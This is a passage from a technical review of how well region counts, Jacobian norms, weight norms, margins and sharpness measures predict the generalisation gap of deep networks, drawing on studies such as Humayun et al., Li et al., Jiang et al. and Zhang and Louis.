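In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) followed this process over long training runs. They looked for grokking, where test accuracy improves long after the network has fitted its training data, and for delayed robustness, a late rise in accuracy under adversarial attack.

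Their version of local complexity counts units rather than the amount of boundary. They choose 25 random perpendicular directions and place a point on each side of the image along each direction, usually at distance 0.005. They pass these 50 points through the network and count the units that are on for some points and off for others. For the small network at (2, 1), with the two axes as directions, the count is two at a distance of 1.2, because the second and third units switch, and zero at a distance of 0.8.

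The method is approximate because each layer distorts the arrangement of the points. Humayun and colleagues compared its results with exact region counts at 20 stages of training a network on MNIST, and the two followed similar curves.

Their main MNIST experiment used a four-layer network of width 200 and 1,000 training images. The number of linear regions around the images fell at first, then rose, and fell again from about step 10,000. Accuracy under adversarial attack began to improve at about the same time as this second fall. Accuracy on ordinary training and test images had already peaked during the first fall, and test accuracy did not improve further as the count changed. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 also became robust long after it had learned to classify ordinary test images.

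Test accuracy itself improved late in two more artificial settings, an MNIST network whose initial weights were eight times their usual size and a transformer trained on modular addition. In both, the number of linear regions near the data fell as the network began to generalise. Late in the MNIST network's training, the boundaries between regions had gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Humayun and colleagues counted the regions in four equal areas of a plane and found 123,156 and 88,362 in two areas near the decision boundary, compared with 33,273 and 32,018 in two areas away from it.

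Adding more correctly labelled MNIST images made the final fall happen earlier, while adding more randomly labelled ones delayed it. This fits the idea that memorising requires many boundaries near the data. But the evidence that the fall causes better generalisation is mainly its timing, and Humayun and colleagues have no theory of why it comes so late.

Batch normalisation is an exception. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it raised the region count and prevented delayed robustness. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation trained on all of ImageNet, the count around test images kept increasing. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation centring each unit's weighted sum on the data, which pulls the unit's boundary towards the training images. The small regions that Zhang and Wu found probably have the same cause. Comparing region density between networks with and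 without batch normalisation would therefore be a poor way to tell which generalises better.

Patel and Montúfar repeated the MNIST experiment using their own definition of local complexity. Their network had the same shape, and its initial weights were twice the usual size. The density of boundaries and the total variation both dropped late in training, while robustness to attack increased. This confirms the late fall under a different measure, but the improvement was again in robustness.

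### Why architecture search prefers more regions

Architecture search automates the choice of a network's design. Some methods, such as TE-NAS, avoid training every candidate by counting the activation patterns each one produces at initialisation and favouring those with more. The usual argument, mentioned in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), is that more linear regions let a network represent more functions.

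Before training, different patterns help a network to treat different inputs differently. If every training image had the same activation pattern, the untrained network would be a single affine map on all of them. Patterns also affect what the network learns from each image. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, the derivative of the output with respect to the incoming weights of unit i is aᵢx if the unit is on and zero if it is off, where aᵢ is the unit's outgoing weight. For two images x and x′, the dot product of these derivatives is

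(x · x′) × sum of aᵢ² over the units that are on for both images.

This product determines how much a small training step on one image changes the output for the other. If few units are on for both, the network can more easily learn different answers for the two images.

Preferring many patterns before training is compatible with preferring few boundaries near the data afterwards. A thousand training images can lie in a thousand different linear regions while most of the boundaries lie between the classes and few lie close to any image. The two preferences also serve different aims. The goal of architecture search is to find designs that will reach high test accuracy, which requires fitting the training data as well as keeping the generalisation gap small, whereas Novak and colleagues compared only networks that had already fitted the training data.

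Network size may explain part of the success of scores based on region counts. The expected number of regions at initialisation grows with the number of units, so a method that selects for more regions tends to select larger networks. Where larger networks generalise better, a high count at initialisation would therefore go with high test accuracy. The same dependence on size explains why the transition count failed to predict the generalisation gap.

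### Decision regions and double descent

The number of decision regions does not depend directly on the number of units, because a boundary counts only if the predicted label changes there. On the line from (2, 1) to (−1, −2), the small network has three linear pieces but predicts the first class throughout, so there is only one decision region. The number of decision regions also stays the same when the last layer is multiplied by a positive constant, unlike either version of the Jacobian norm.

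*Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) examined decision regions on planes through three training images. ResNet-18 networks of different widths were trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with correct labels or with 20% of the labels wrong. With wrong labels, the narrow networks had their lowest test error at width 4. Test error peaked at width 10, near the interpolation threshold, and fell as the width increased towards the standard 64.

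The decision regions showed the same pattern. Near width 10 they broke into many small fragments, even on planes through three correctly labelled images, and the fragments changed from one training run to the next. Very narrow and very wide networks had fewer, smoother regions. The regions also depended on the position of the plane. When Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the three images, the regions were smooth and had little structure.

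The fragmentation score is the average number of decision regions on such planes. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, confirmed that the score follows test error through double descent, using four-layer convolutional networks and 500 planes per network. They then tried it on a public benchmark of trained convolutional networks, where each task is to rank a group of networks by generalisation gap using only training data.

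Kendall's rank correlation averaged 0.54 over the four held-out tasks, which corresponds to ranking about 77% of pairs correctly, and ranged from 0.30 to 0.83. On the four tasks intended for developing measures, the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.76 for three and −0.23 for the other, where the score ranked more pairs incorrectly than correctly.

Accounting for the size of the regions improved the predictions. A plain count gives a tiny region the same weight as a large one, just as the transition count gives every unit switch the same weight. Mouton and colleagues instead chose three images of the same class and measured the share of the plane through them that the network assigned to other classes. This raised the average correlation on the held-out tasks to 0.66.

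### Counting label changes between training images

Li and colleagues report the highest correlations. They mostly count decision regions on straight lines. They pick two training images at random, run the network at 200 points on the line between them and count the stretches over which the predicted label stays the same. The region count is the average over 100 lines.

Two random CIFAR-10 training images belong to different classes nine times out of ten. If a network fits the training set perfectly, the line between two such images crosses at least two regions, and the line between two images of the same class crosses at least one. The average count is therefore at least 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Any excess comes from extra label changes, such as a segment classified as "bird" on the line between a truck and a frog.

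Li and colleagues trained each architecture with 27 combinations of settings and averaged the results over three random seeds:

- learning rate 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001
- batch size 256, 512 or 1,024
- weight decay 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷

On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the region count and the generalisation gap was 0.98 within each of three architectures (ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 and SENet-18) and 0.93 across all three. The correlations within each of nine architectures ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.78 to 0.97 on ImageNet. Counting regions in spaces of two to five dimensions gave correlations between 0.84 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10.

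These correlations are strong, but each comes from a narrow range of networks. Each correlation within an architecture is based on 27 combinations of only three hyperparameters, and the learning rate varies by a factor of 100. Larger learning rates gave both fewer regions and smaller gaps. If the learning rate accounted for 95% of the variance in both quantities, and the averages for its three values lay on a straight line, the overall correlation would be 0.95 even if the count and the gap were unrelated among networks with the same learning rate. Li and colleagues do not report correlations with the learning rate held fixed. The lower and more variable results of Mouton and colleagues are a better guide to how well the number of decision regions predicts generalisation across a wider range of networks, though they use a different statistic and a different way of counting.

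Data augmentation with random crops and flips reduced both the region count and the generalisation gap, but the augmented networks generalised better than their counts alone would suggest. Among these networks, the correlation between count and gap remained high. Region counts are therefore easier to interpret when comparing networks trained with the same augmentation.

The correlation also depends on the stage of training. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the count and the gap averaged over the different settings:

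| Epoch | Correlation | Generalisation gap (points) | Region count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.13 |
| 20 | −0.53 | 11.2 | 3.14 |
| 40 | −0.29 | 7.3 | 3.02 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 18.2 | 3.10 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 30.4 | 3.25 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 31.6 | 3.26 |

At epoch 20, networks with more regions tended to have smaller gaps. The networks had probably fitted their training data to different degrees by then, and a network that has learned little has a small gap. Between epochs 20 and 200, the average gap almost tripled, while the average count rose by only 4%. The count can therefore be used to rank finished networks, even though it does not track the growth of the gap during training. The final gap of 31.6 points is also large. It implies a test accuracy of at most 68.4%, whereas Somepalli and colleagues reached 95.3% with a ResNet-18 trained with augmentation.

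### Why a large learning rate might give fewer regions

Li and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the effect of the learning rate. It applies to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and a single output whose sign gives the label. The output weights are fixed at 1 or −1, and full-batch gradient descent trains the other weights on a squared-error loss. The theorem makes three assumptions:

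- Every training input has length at least r.
- No hidden unit's weighted sum is ever exactly zero at a training input.
- After some point in training, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) stays proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate.

The last assumption comes from experiments in which sharpness stays around 2/η, the limit of stability described earlier. Under these assumptions, the average number of decision regions on a line between two training inputs is at most a constant times N/(r²η), where N is the number of training examples.

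The proof links the number of regions to the number of active units, and the number of active units to sharpness. Along a straight line, each hidden unit switches at most once, and a unit that switches is on at exactly one end. So the number of switches is at most the number of units on at one end plus the number on at the other. With k switches, the output has at most k + 1 straight pieces. Each piece crosses zero at most once, so there are at most k + 2 decision regions.

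For the second link, the Hessian of the loss on one example has a largest eigenvalue equal to the number of active units times the squared length of the input. Averaging over the training set gives

sharpness ≥ (r²/N) × average number of active units.

Low sharpness therefore allows only a few active units, which in turn allow only a few regions. Combining the two steps gives

average region count ≤ 2N × sharpness / r² + 2.

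The argument bounds the number of linear pieces on the line, and therefore the number of both linear regions and decision regions there, but it does not bound the generalisation gap.

The bound is numerically loose. With 50,000 examples, r² = 3,000 and a sharpness of 20, the limit is about 670 regions at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 67,000 at 0.001. The deep networks in the experiments had average counts between about 2 and 20, although the theorem does not apply to them. Li and colleagues show that the factor N is unavoidable in the worst case, where the training points lie on a line with alternating labels, but they expect a better bound for more realistic data.

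They also compared the region count with two simpler measures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: the distance of the weights from their initial values and the average output margin on the training set. Their plots show only a weak relationship between either measure and the gap. Both measures also change under the layer rescalings described earlier, which leave every predicted label the same. The comparison leaves out scale-corrected versions of these measures, which are stronger competitors.

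## Comparison with norm-based and margin-based predictors

Unlike the Jacobian norm and the number of linear regions, most complexity measures that come from theorems use the weights, often together with the output margin. They usually take less computation and need no test images. The input-space measures therefore have to predict the generalisation gap better to justify the extra computation and data.

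### The rival measures

For a network with weight matrices Wᵢ, which started training at Wᵢ⁰, the main weight-based measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | √( Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖² ), with Frobenius norms | 2.65 |
| Distance from initialisation | √( Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ⁰‖² ), with Frobenius norms | depends on the start |
| Product of spectral norms | ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × …, with spectral norms | 2.45 |
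| Path norm | √( sum over all input-to-output paths of the product of squared weights ) | 2 |

The path norm takes only one forward pass to compute. It is the square root of the sum of the outputs when every weight is squared and the input is all ones. In the small network, the hidden units then receive 1, 1 and 2, the logits are 3 and 1, and the path norm is √(3 + 1) = 2.

The path norm is related to the logit Jacobian, because each entry of the Jacobian is the sum of the weight products along the paths whose units are all on. The path norm also includes the paths that are off, and it squares each product before summing, so paths cannot reinforce or cancel each other. At (2, 1), two paths lead from x₁ to the first logit, each with product 1. They contribute (1 + 1)² = 4 to the squared Jacobian norm but 1² + 1² = 2 to the squared path norm. The Jacobian norm there is 2.449, which exceeds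 the path norm, so the path norm is not an upper bound.

In 2017, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a generalisation bound that combines the product of spectral norms with the output margin. Jiang and colleagues use a version for convolutional networks, whose main term is

R = (1/γ²) · Πᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖² · Σⱼ ( ‖Wⱼ − Wⱼ⁰‖_F² / ‖Wⱼ‖² ),

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm and ‖·‖_F the Frobenius norm. The test error is at most the share of training examples with output margin at most γ, plus a term that grows as √(R/n) for n examples. The reference weights Wⱼ⁰ can be the initial weights or zero. With zero, and γ = 1, R for the small network is 6 × (4/3 + 3/2) = 17.

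The output margin can also serve as a measure by itself. Because the smallest margin depends on a single training example, Jiang and colleagues use the 10th percentile of the training margins, γ, and take 1/γ² as the complexity measure. A 2018 study by Jiang and three co-authors used the whole distribution of margins. Jiang and colleagues note as limits of that work that its networks did not vary in depth, that some differed widely in training error, and that some of its measures had parameters that had to be fitted to a set of networks whose generalisation gaps were already known.

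Sharpness measures are based on how much the weights can change before the training error rises. The most successful version allows each weight to change in proportion to its size. Let α be the largest fraction such that no change of up to α|w| in each weight w raises the training error above 10%. The measure is 1/α², so it is high when small changes to the weights can raise the error above 10%.

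The table compares these measures with the two input-space measures. "Layers rescaled" means multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by the same constant, and "logits scaled" means multiplying only the last layer by one.

| Measure | Data needed | Main cost | Changes if layers rescaled | Changes if logits scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | Unlabelled test inputs | One backward pass per class and input | No | Yes |
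| Transition count | Unlabelled test inputs | Many forward passes per input | No | No |
| Distance from initialisation | None, but needs the initial weights | One sum over the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Product of spectral norms | None | One singular value per layer | No | Yes |
| Path norm | None | One forward pass | No | Yes |
| Output margin | Labelled training data | One forward pass per example | No | Yes |
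| Spectral margin bound, zero reference | Labelled training data | Singular values and margins | No | No |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | Labelled training data | Repeated searches for harmful weight changes | No | No |

The spectral margin bound is invariant to logit scaling because R has the squared product of spectral norms in its numerator and the squared margin in its denominator. If the bound uses the initial weights as its reference, it loses both kinds of invariance.

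### How to test a predictor

The simplest test is to train many networks and compute Kendall's rank correlation τ between a measure and the generalisation gap. If no two networks tie, the share of pairs that the measure ranks correctly is (1 + τ)/2.

A high τ can be misleading. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps. They consider a measure that ranks networks by depth and orders those of equal depth at random. It reaches τ = 0.362, although it uses no information beyond the architecture.

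Jiang and colleagues' granulated Kendall coefficient, Ψ, compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. They varied seven hyperparameters with three values each, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. To test a measure on learning rate, for example, they fix the other six hyperparameters, compute τ for the three resulting networks, and average the result over all 729 ways of fixing the six. Ψ is the mean of the seven averages. The measure based only on depth does well on one hyperparameter and no better than chance on the rest, so its Ψ is 0.11.

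Only about 15,000 of the 2.4 million pairs of networks differ in a single hyperparameter. Ψ depends entirely on these pairs, while τ mostly reflects pairs that differ in more than one. A measure can therefore do well on one coefficient and badly on the other.

A third test tries to rule out hyperparameters as a common cause of the measure and the gap. Take two networks a and b, and record whether a has the higher measure and whether a has the larger gap. The mutual information between the two answers is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Jiang and colleagues compute it with the values of a set S of hyperparameters already known for both networks, and divide by the uncertainty about the gap that remains once S is known. The score is the lowest value over all sets S of at most two hyperparameters:

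score = min over S of I(measure order; gap order | S) / H(gap order | S).

The number of parameters scores zero here because depth and width determine it completely. Passing the test does not prove causation, since a measure that merely encoded three hyperparameters could also pass, because knowing two of them leaves the third free to vary. The score also ignores direction, so a measure that consistently ranks networks backwards scores as well as one that ranks them correctly.

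### Results for weight norms, margins and sharpness

Jiang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached about 0.01, and discarded the few that did not reach that loss. If all networks had trained for the same number of epochs instead, some would have fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. A common final loss also keeps the networks' logit scales more alike, which helps any measure that depends on that scale.

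| Measure | τ | Ψ | Conditional-independence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral margin bound, zero reference | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.013 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Inverse output margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.005 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| *True gap plus random noise* | *0.714* | *0.487* | *0.164* |

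The last row gives the scores of a predictor that equals each network's true gap plus noise with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The sharpness measure scores higher than this predictor on Ψ but not on τ. Networks that differ in only one hyperparameter often have similar gaps, so even small errors change their order.

The spectral margin bound ranks only about 23% of pairs correctly, and its correlation with the generalisation gap is negative for each of the seven hyperparameters. This is consistent with the theorem, because an upper bound far above the true gap can rise while the gap falls. Depth accounts for much of the failure, since every extra layer adds a factor to the product of spectral norms in the bound. Conditioning on the depth of both networks reduces the mutual information between the bound and the gap from 0.219 to 0.081.

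Changing the formula shows how much depth can distort τ. Jiang and colleagues also tried multiplying the number of layers d by the d-th root of the product of squared spectral norms. This changes no rankings among networks of equal depth, so six of the seven averages stay the same, but the average for depth goes from −0.909 to 0.909. As a result, τ rises from −0.559 to 0.102, while Ψ only rises from −0.482 to −0.223. For Frobenius norms, the same change moves τ from −0.297 to 0.418.

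Distance from initialisation fails for another reason. Its correlation with the gap is −0.718 when learning rate varies and −0.833 when dropout varies. Raising either usually reduced the gap but moved the weights further from where they started. A large distance can therefore reflect how a network was trained rather than a more complicated function. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that both this distance and the output margin were weakly related to the gap.

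The output margin has a small positive correlation with the gap when inverted, which means that larger margins go with smaller gaps. For dropout, however, the correlation is −0.593. (One of the appendix tables in the study gives all the margin correlations with the opposite sign. It probably lists the margin itself, because a separate experiment with the median margin agrees with the signs used here.)

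The path norm has a positive correlation for every hyperparameter, but the correlation is much stronger for depth, at 0.934, than for the other six, where it averages 0.21. It is weakest for learning rate, at 0.049. The sharpness measure averages 0.46 over the same six.

### An input-gradient measure in the same experiments

Jiang and colleagues include neither the Jacobian norm nor a region count in their main analysis. But their appendix tables contain a measure called "input grad norm", which the paper never defines. The name suggests the norm of the gradient of the loss or the output with respect to the input, presumably at training images, since Jiang and colleagues do not let complexity measures use held-out data.

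If the measure uses the gradient of the cross-entropy, the formula given earlier implies that the gradient's length is roughly √M(1 − e^(−l)), where l is the loss and M is the mean squared length of a logit's gradient. Since l is close to 0.01 for every network, differences between networks would come mainly from M, and the measure would be close to a logit Jacobian norm that partly controls for logit scale.

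Jiang and colleagues give results for this measure as averages over five repetitions on CIFAR-10 and for one run on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 τ | CIFAR-10 Ψ | SVHN τ | SVHN Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient norm | 0.384 | 0.337 | 0.636 | 0.217 |
| Path norm | 0.372 | 0.298 | 0.563 | 0.294 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.481 | 0.512 | 0.568 | 0.517 |
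| Spectral margin bound, zero reference | −0.535 | −0.438 | −0.616 | −0.329 |

On CIFAR-10, the input gradient norm correlates positively with the generalisation gap for all seven hyperparameters, while the spectral margin bound correlates negatively for all seven. The difference is striking because both measures concern how steep the logits are. The input gradient norm measures the slope at the data, and the product of spectral norms in the bound is an upper limit on that slope, computed from the weights. The input gradient norm also has the fourth-highest conditional-independence score in the appendix, 0.043, behind the sharpness measure and two versions of the spectral measure. If either network in a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap, a measure that ranked about 62% of pairs correctly would get the same score.

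The SVHN result is weaker than it looks, because the input gradient norm's τ of 0.636 could come almost entirely from depth, which alone gives 0.624. The gradient norm's correlation is 0.996 for depth and 0.628 for dropout, but −0.229 for learning rate and below 0.06 for the other four hyperparameters. Without depth, the average correlation on SVHN is 0.09 for the gradient norm and 0.18 for the path norm. On CIFAR-10 the gradient norm has the higher average, 0.29 compared with 0.19 for the path norm.

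The stopping rule also affects the result. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training on CIFAR-10 at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, Ψ for the input gradient norm fell to 0.150, and the path norm did better, at 0.345. At the higher loss, differences in how well the networks fit individual training images may hide differences in slope.

These results cannot show how well the measure of Novak and colleagues would predict generalisation, because that measure uses the probability Jacobian on test images. They are also not directly comparable with the correlations that Mouton and colleagues obtained from decision regions, because their networks came from a different collection, assembled for a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation.

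### Measures that change when the error does not

Two networks with nearly the same test error should get similar values from a good complexity measure. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that many weight-based measures give them very different ones. One experiment trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with training sets of between 100 and 50,000 images. As the training set grew, the path norm behaved as follows:

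| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Is near 0.1 and both falls and rises |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls about ten-thousandfold |

The test error was nearly the same in all three settings. The path norm differed between them, even after it was divided by the output margin.

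The trend can also reverse with the learning rate. When Zhang and Louis corrupted a growing share of the training labels, the path norm fell at a learning rate of 0.001 and rose at 0.1, using SGD with momentum in both cases. The first result alone would suggest that harder data produce a smaller path norm. These findings agree with the weak correlations that Jiang and colleagues obtained for the path norm, 0.049 for learning rate and 0.153 for optimiser.

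The measures can keep changing after the network has fitted all its training data. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 over training and was still rising after the network reached 100% training accuracy at around epoch 114. With SGD, it slowly declined from about 500 after that point. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps increasing the scale of the logits, which lowers the cross-entropy without changing the predictions.

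They also construct a case in which the weights grow without affecting the function. In a network with normalisation after each layer, multiplying all the normalised weights by a constant c does not change the output. The gradient of the loss with respect to those weights becomes c times smaller, because the same absolute change is now a smaller relative change. A training step therefore has the same effect on the function if the learning rate is c² times larger. Raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay can make the weights grow exponentially while the network computes the same function at every step as under the original schedule. In the experiments, the path norm and several PAC-Bayesian measures grew by many orders of magnitude while test error stayed almost flat.

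Jiang and colleagues fold batch normalisation into the weights before they compute any measure, which would avoid this failure by cancelling the constant c. It would not remove the effects of changing the optimiser or learning rate, which can produce different functions with similar test errors.

To compare many measures, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They took pairs of runs whose test errors were within one percentage point and computed the median difference in the logarithm of each measure. Converted back from logarithms, the typical ratio between the two values was:

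| Measure | Typical ratio between runs with similar test error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Inverse output margin | 1.2 |
| Parameter norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

The ratio for the product is so large because modest differences multiply over many layers. Taking the d-th root of the product for a network with d layers, as in the rescaled measure of Jiang and colleagues, reduced the ratio to 2.4.

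A measure can have a low ratio without being useful. The number of parameters, for example, is perfectly stable because it does not depend on training. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this and also check whether a measure changes with the difficulty of the data. One PAC-Bayesian measure, which divides the squared parameter norm by the variance of the largest random weight noise that the network tolerates, gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors differed clearly.

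They obtained better results from a bound that does not look at the trained weights. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights classifies all n training examples correctly. With high probability, the test error ε of a function drawn at random from those that fit the data satisfies

−log(1 − ε) < ( log(1/P) + log n + a constant ) / (n − 1).

For 10,000 examples and P = e^(−1000), the bound limits the error to about 10%. It ranked the three datasets correctly and fell along with test error as the training set grew. But it has the same value for every network with the same architecture and training data, so it cannot show which learning rate or optimiser leads to better generalisation. It also relies on an approximation for very wide networks, which leaves out the features a network learns during training.

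### Combining sharpness with the size of the function

A single number may lose information if generalisation depends on more than one property of a network. Cheng and colleagues therefore test pairs of measures, one for sharpness and one for complexity, without choosing a formula to combine them. They predict only that a network with lower values of both than another network will have a smaller generalisation gap. Their Pareto contradiction rate is the share of such comparisons in which this prediction is wrong, so guessing would give about 50%.

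They combine four sharpness measures with four complexity measures: the parameter norm, the path norm, the product of spectral norms and what they call the function norm. They correct the path norm and the product of spectral norms for depth by taking a root. To compute the function norm, they run the network on a fixed set of images, subtract each image's average logit from its logits, and take the square root of the sum of squares over all classes and images. For the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2), the centred logits of the small network are (1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5), so its function norm is √2.5, or about 1.58.

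At least 48 networks were trained for each combination of architecture, optimiser and dataset, and those with a training loss of at most 0.01 were kept. The table shows contradiction rates for networks pooled from several of these combinations. Sharpness here is the average rise in training loss when each weight changes at random by about half its size.

| Complexity measure paired with sharpness | Four architectures | Several architectures and optimisers | Several architectures and datasets |
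|---|---|---|---|
| Function norm | 2.1% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Parameter norm | 29.9% | 27.0% | 30.7% |
| Path norm | 36.8% | 25.8% | 36.1% |
| Product of spectral norms | 28.2% | 19.6% | 32.7% |

Within one combination, the parameter norm often did about as well as the function norm, but not when the pool included different architectures. A linear formula in sharpness and function norm explained 88% of the variation in the gap across the four architectures, compared with 17% for sharpness and parameter norm. With several optimisers in the pool, the formula with the function norm explained 32% and the one with the path norm explained 61%, although the path norm led to more contradictions.

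The function norm also failed in one case, wide residual networks without batch normalisation, where its contradiction rate with the same sharpness measure was 31.3%. No other pair did well on these networks either.

The contradiction rate leaves out every comparison in which the two measures disagree. A pair of measures that often disagree would yield few predictions but could still have a low rate. The rate is therefore not directly comparable with τ, which counts every pair of networks.

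Logit scale offers a simpler explanation for some of the function norm's success. Cheng and colleagues define the generalisation gap as test loss minus training loss. Larger logits raise both the function norm and the loss on confident mistakes without changing accuracy. The same connection helped Forouzesh and colleagues' measure. Repeating the comparison with the gap in accuracy would show how much of the result depends on logit scale.

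Their sharpness results suggest another possible improvement to the Jacobian norm. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, with the parameter norm as the complexity measure, the contradiction rate was 49.5% when they measured sharpness by second derivatives at the trained weights, and 3.4% when they measured the rise in loss after a large change to the weights. The Jacobian is also a derivative at a point, so it can miss steep parts of the function nearby. Measuring the change in output after a larger step in the input might predict the gap better, though this result about weights does not establish that.

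### Whether the Jacobian norm would pass the same tests

Neither Zhang and Louis nor Cheng and colleagues test the Jacobian norm or the number of linear regions. Some of the results of such tests follow from the definitions, and earlier experiments suggest others.

The Jacobian norm is unaffected by any change to the weights that leaves the function the same, including the exponential growth of the weights in a normalised network. This is an advantage over the parameter norm and the distance from initialisation.

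The effects of changing the optimiser or learning rate are harder to predict, because these changes can alter the logit scale. The logit Jacobian norm would probably fail the requirement to settle once the network has fitted its training data, since it rose throughout training in the double-descent experiments.

The probability norm may be steadier than its value at a single image suggests. For two classes, it equals √2 σ₁σ₂‖g‖ at each input, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the class probabilities and g is the gradient of the difference between the logits. Multiplying the logits by s makes g larger by a factor of s. It also makes the band of inputs around the decision boundary, where neither probability is close to zero, narrower by the same factor. If the test inputs are spread smoothly across the boundary, these effects cancel in the average, which approaches

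√2 × (share of test inputs per unit of distance at the decision boundary).

At a large logit scale, the Jacobian norm would then measure how densely the data lie near the decision boundary, whatever the exact scale. With a finite test set, this measure becomes unreliable when the band around the boundary where the network is unsure is too narrow to contain many images. If the logit differences of 10,000 test images are spread evenly between −10 and 10, about 2,000 of them lie between −2 and 2, where the network is noticeably unsure. If the logits become 1,000 times larger, only about two images remain in that range, and the average Jacobian norm depends almost entirely on them.

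The Jacobian norm might do less well on Ψ than it does in scatter plots. Two results count against it. In the batch-size result of MacDonald and colleagues, a smaller norm went with a larger generalisation gap, and in the dropout result of Hoffman and colleagues, the largest logit norm went with the highest accuracy. However, in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the input gradient norm had a correlation of 0.263 for dropout. The difference may be because Jiang and colleagues stopped training every network at the same loss, which prevents large differences in how confident the networks are on their training data.

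The Jacobian norm has passed one test of whether it reflects the difficulty of the data, Novak and colleagues' comparison of true and random labels. Using the norm to rank different datasets would be less meaningful unless their images had the same size and scaling.

Neither kind of rescaling changes the transition count, but adding hidden units that do not affect the output can raise it. It also has the same weakness as the number of parameters, because it depends on network size. On the networks of Jiang and colleagues, it would probably rise with depth and width, while the generalisation gap usually fell.
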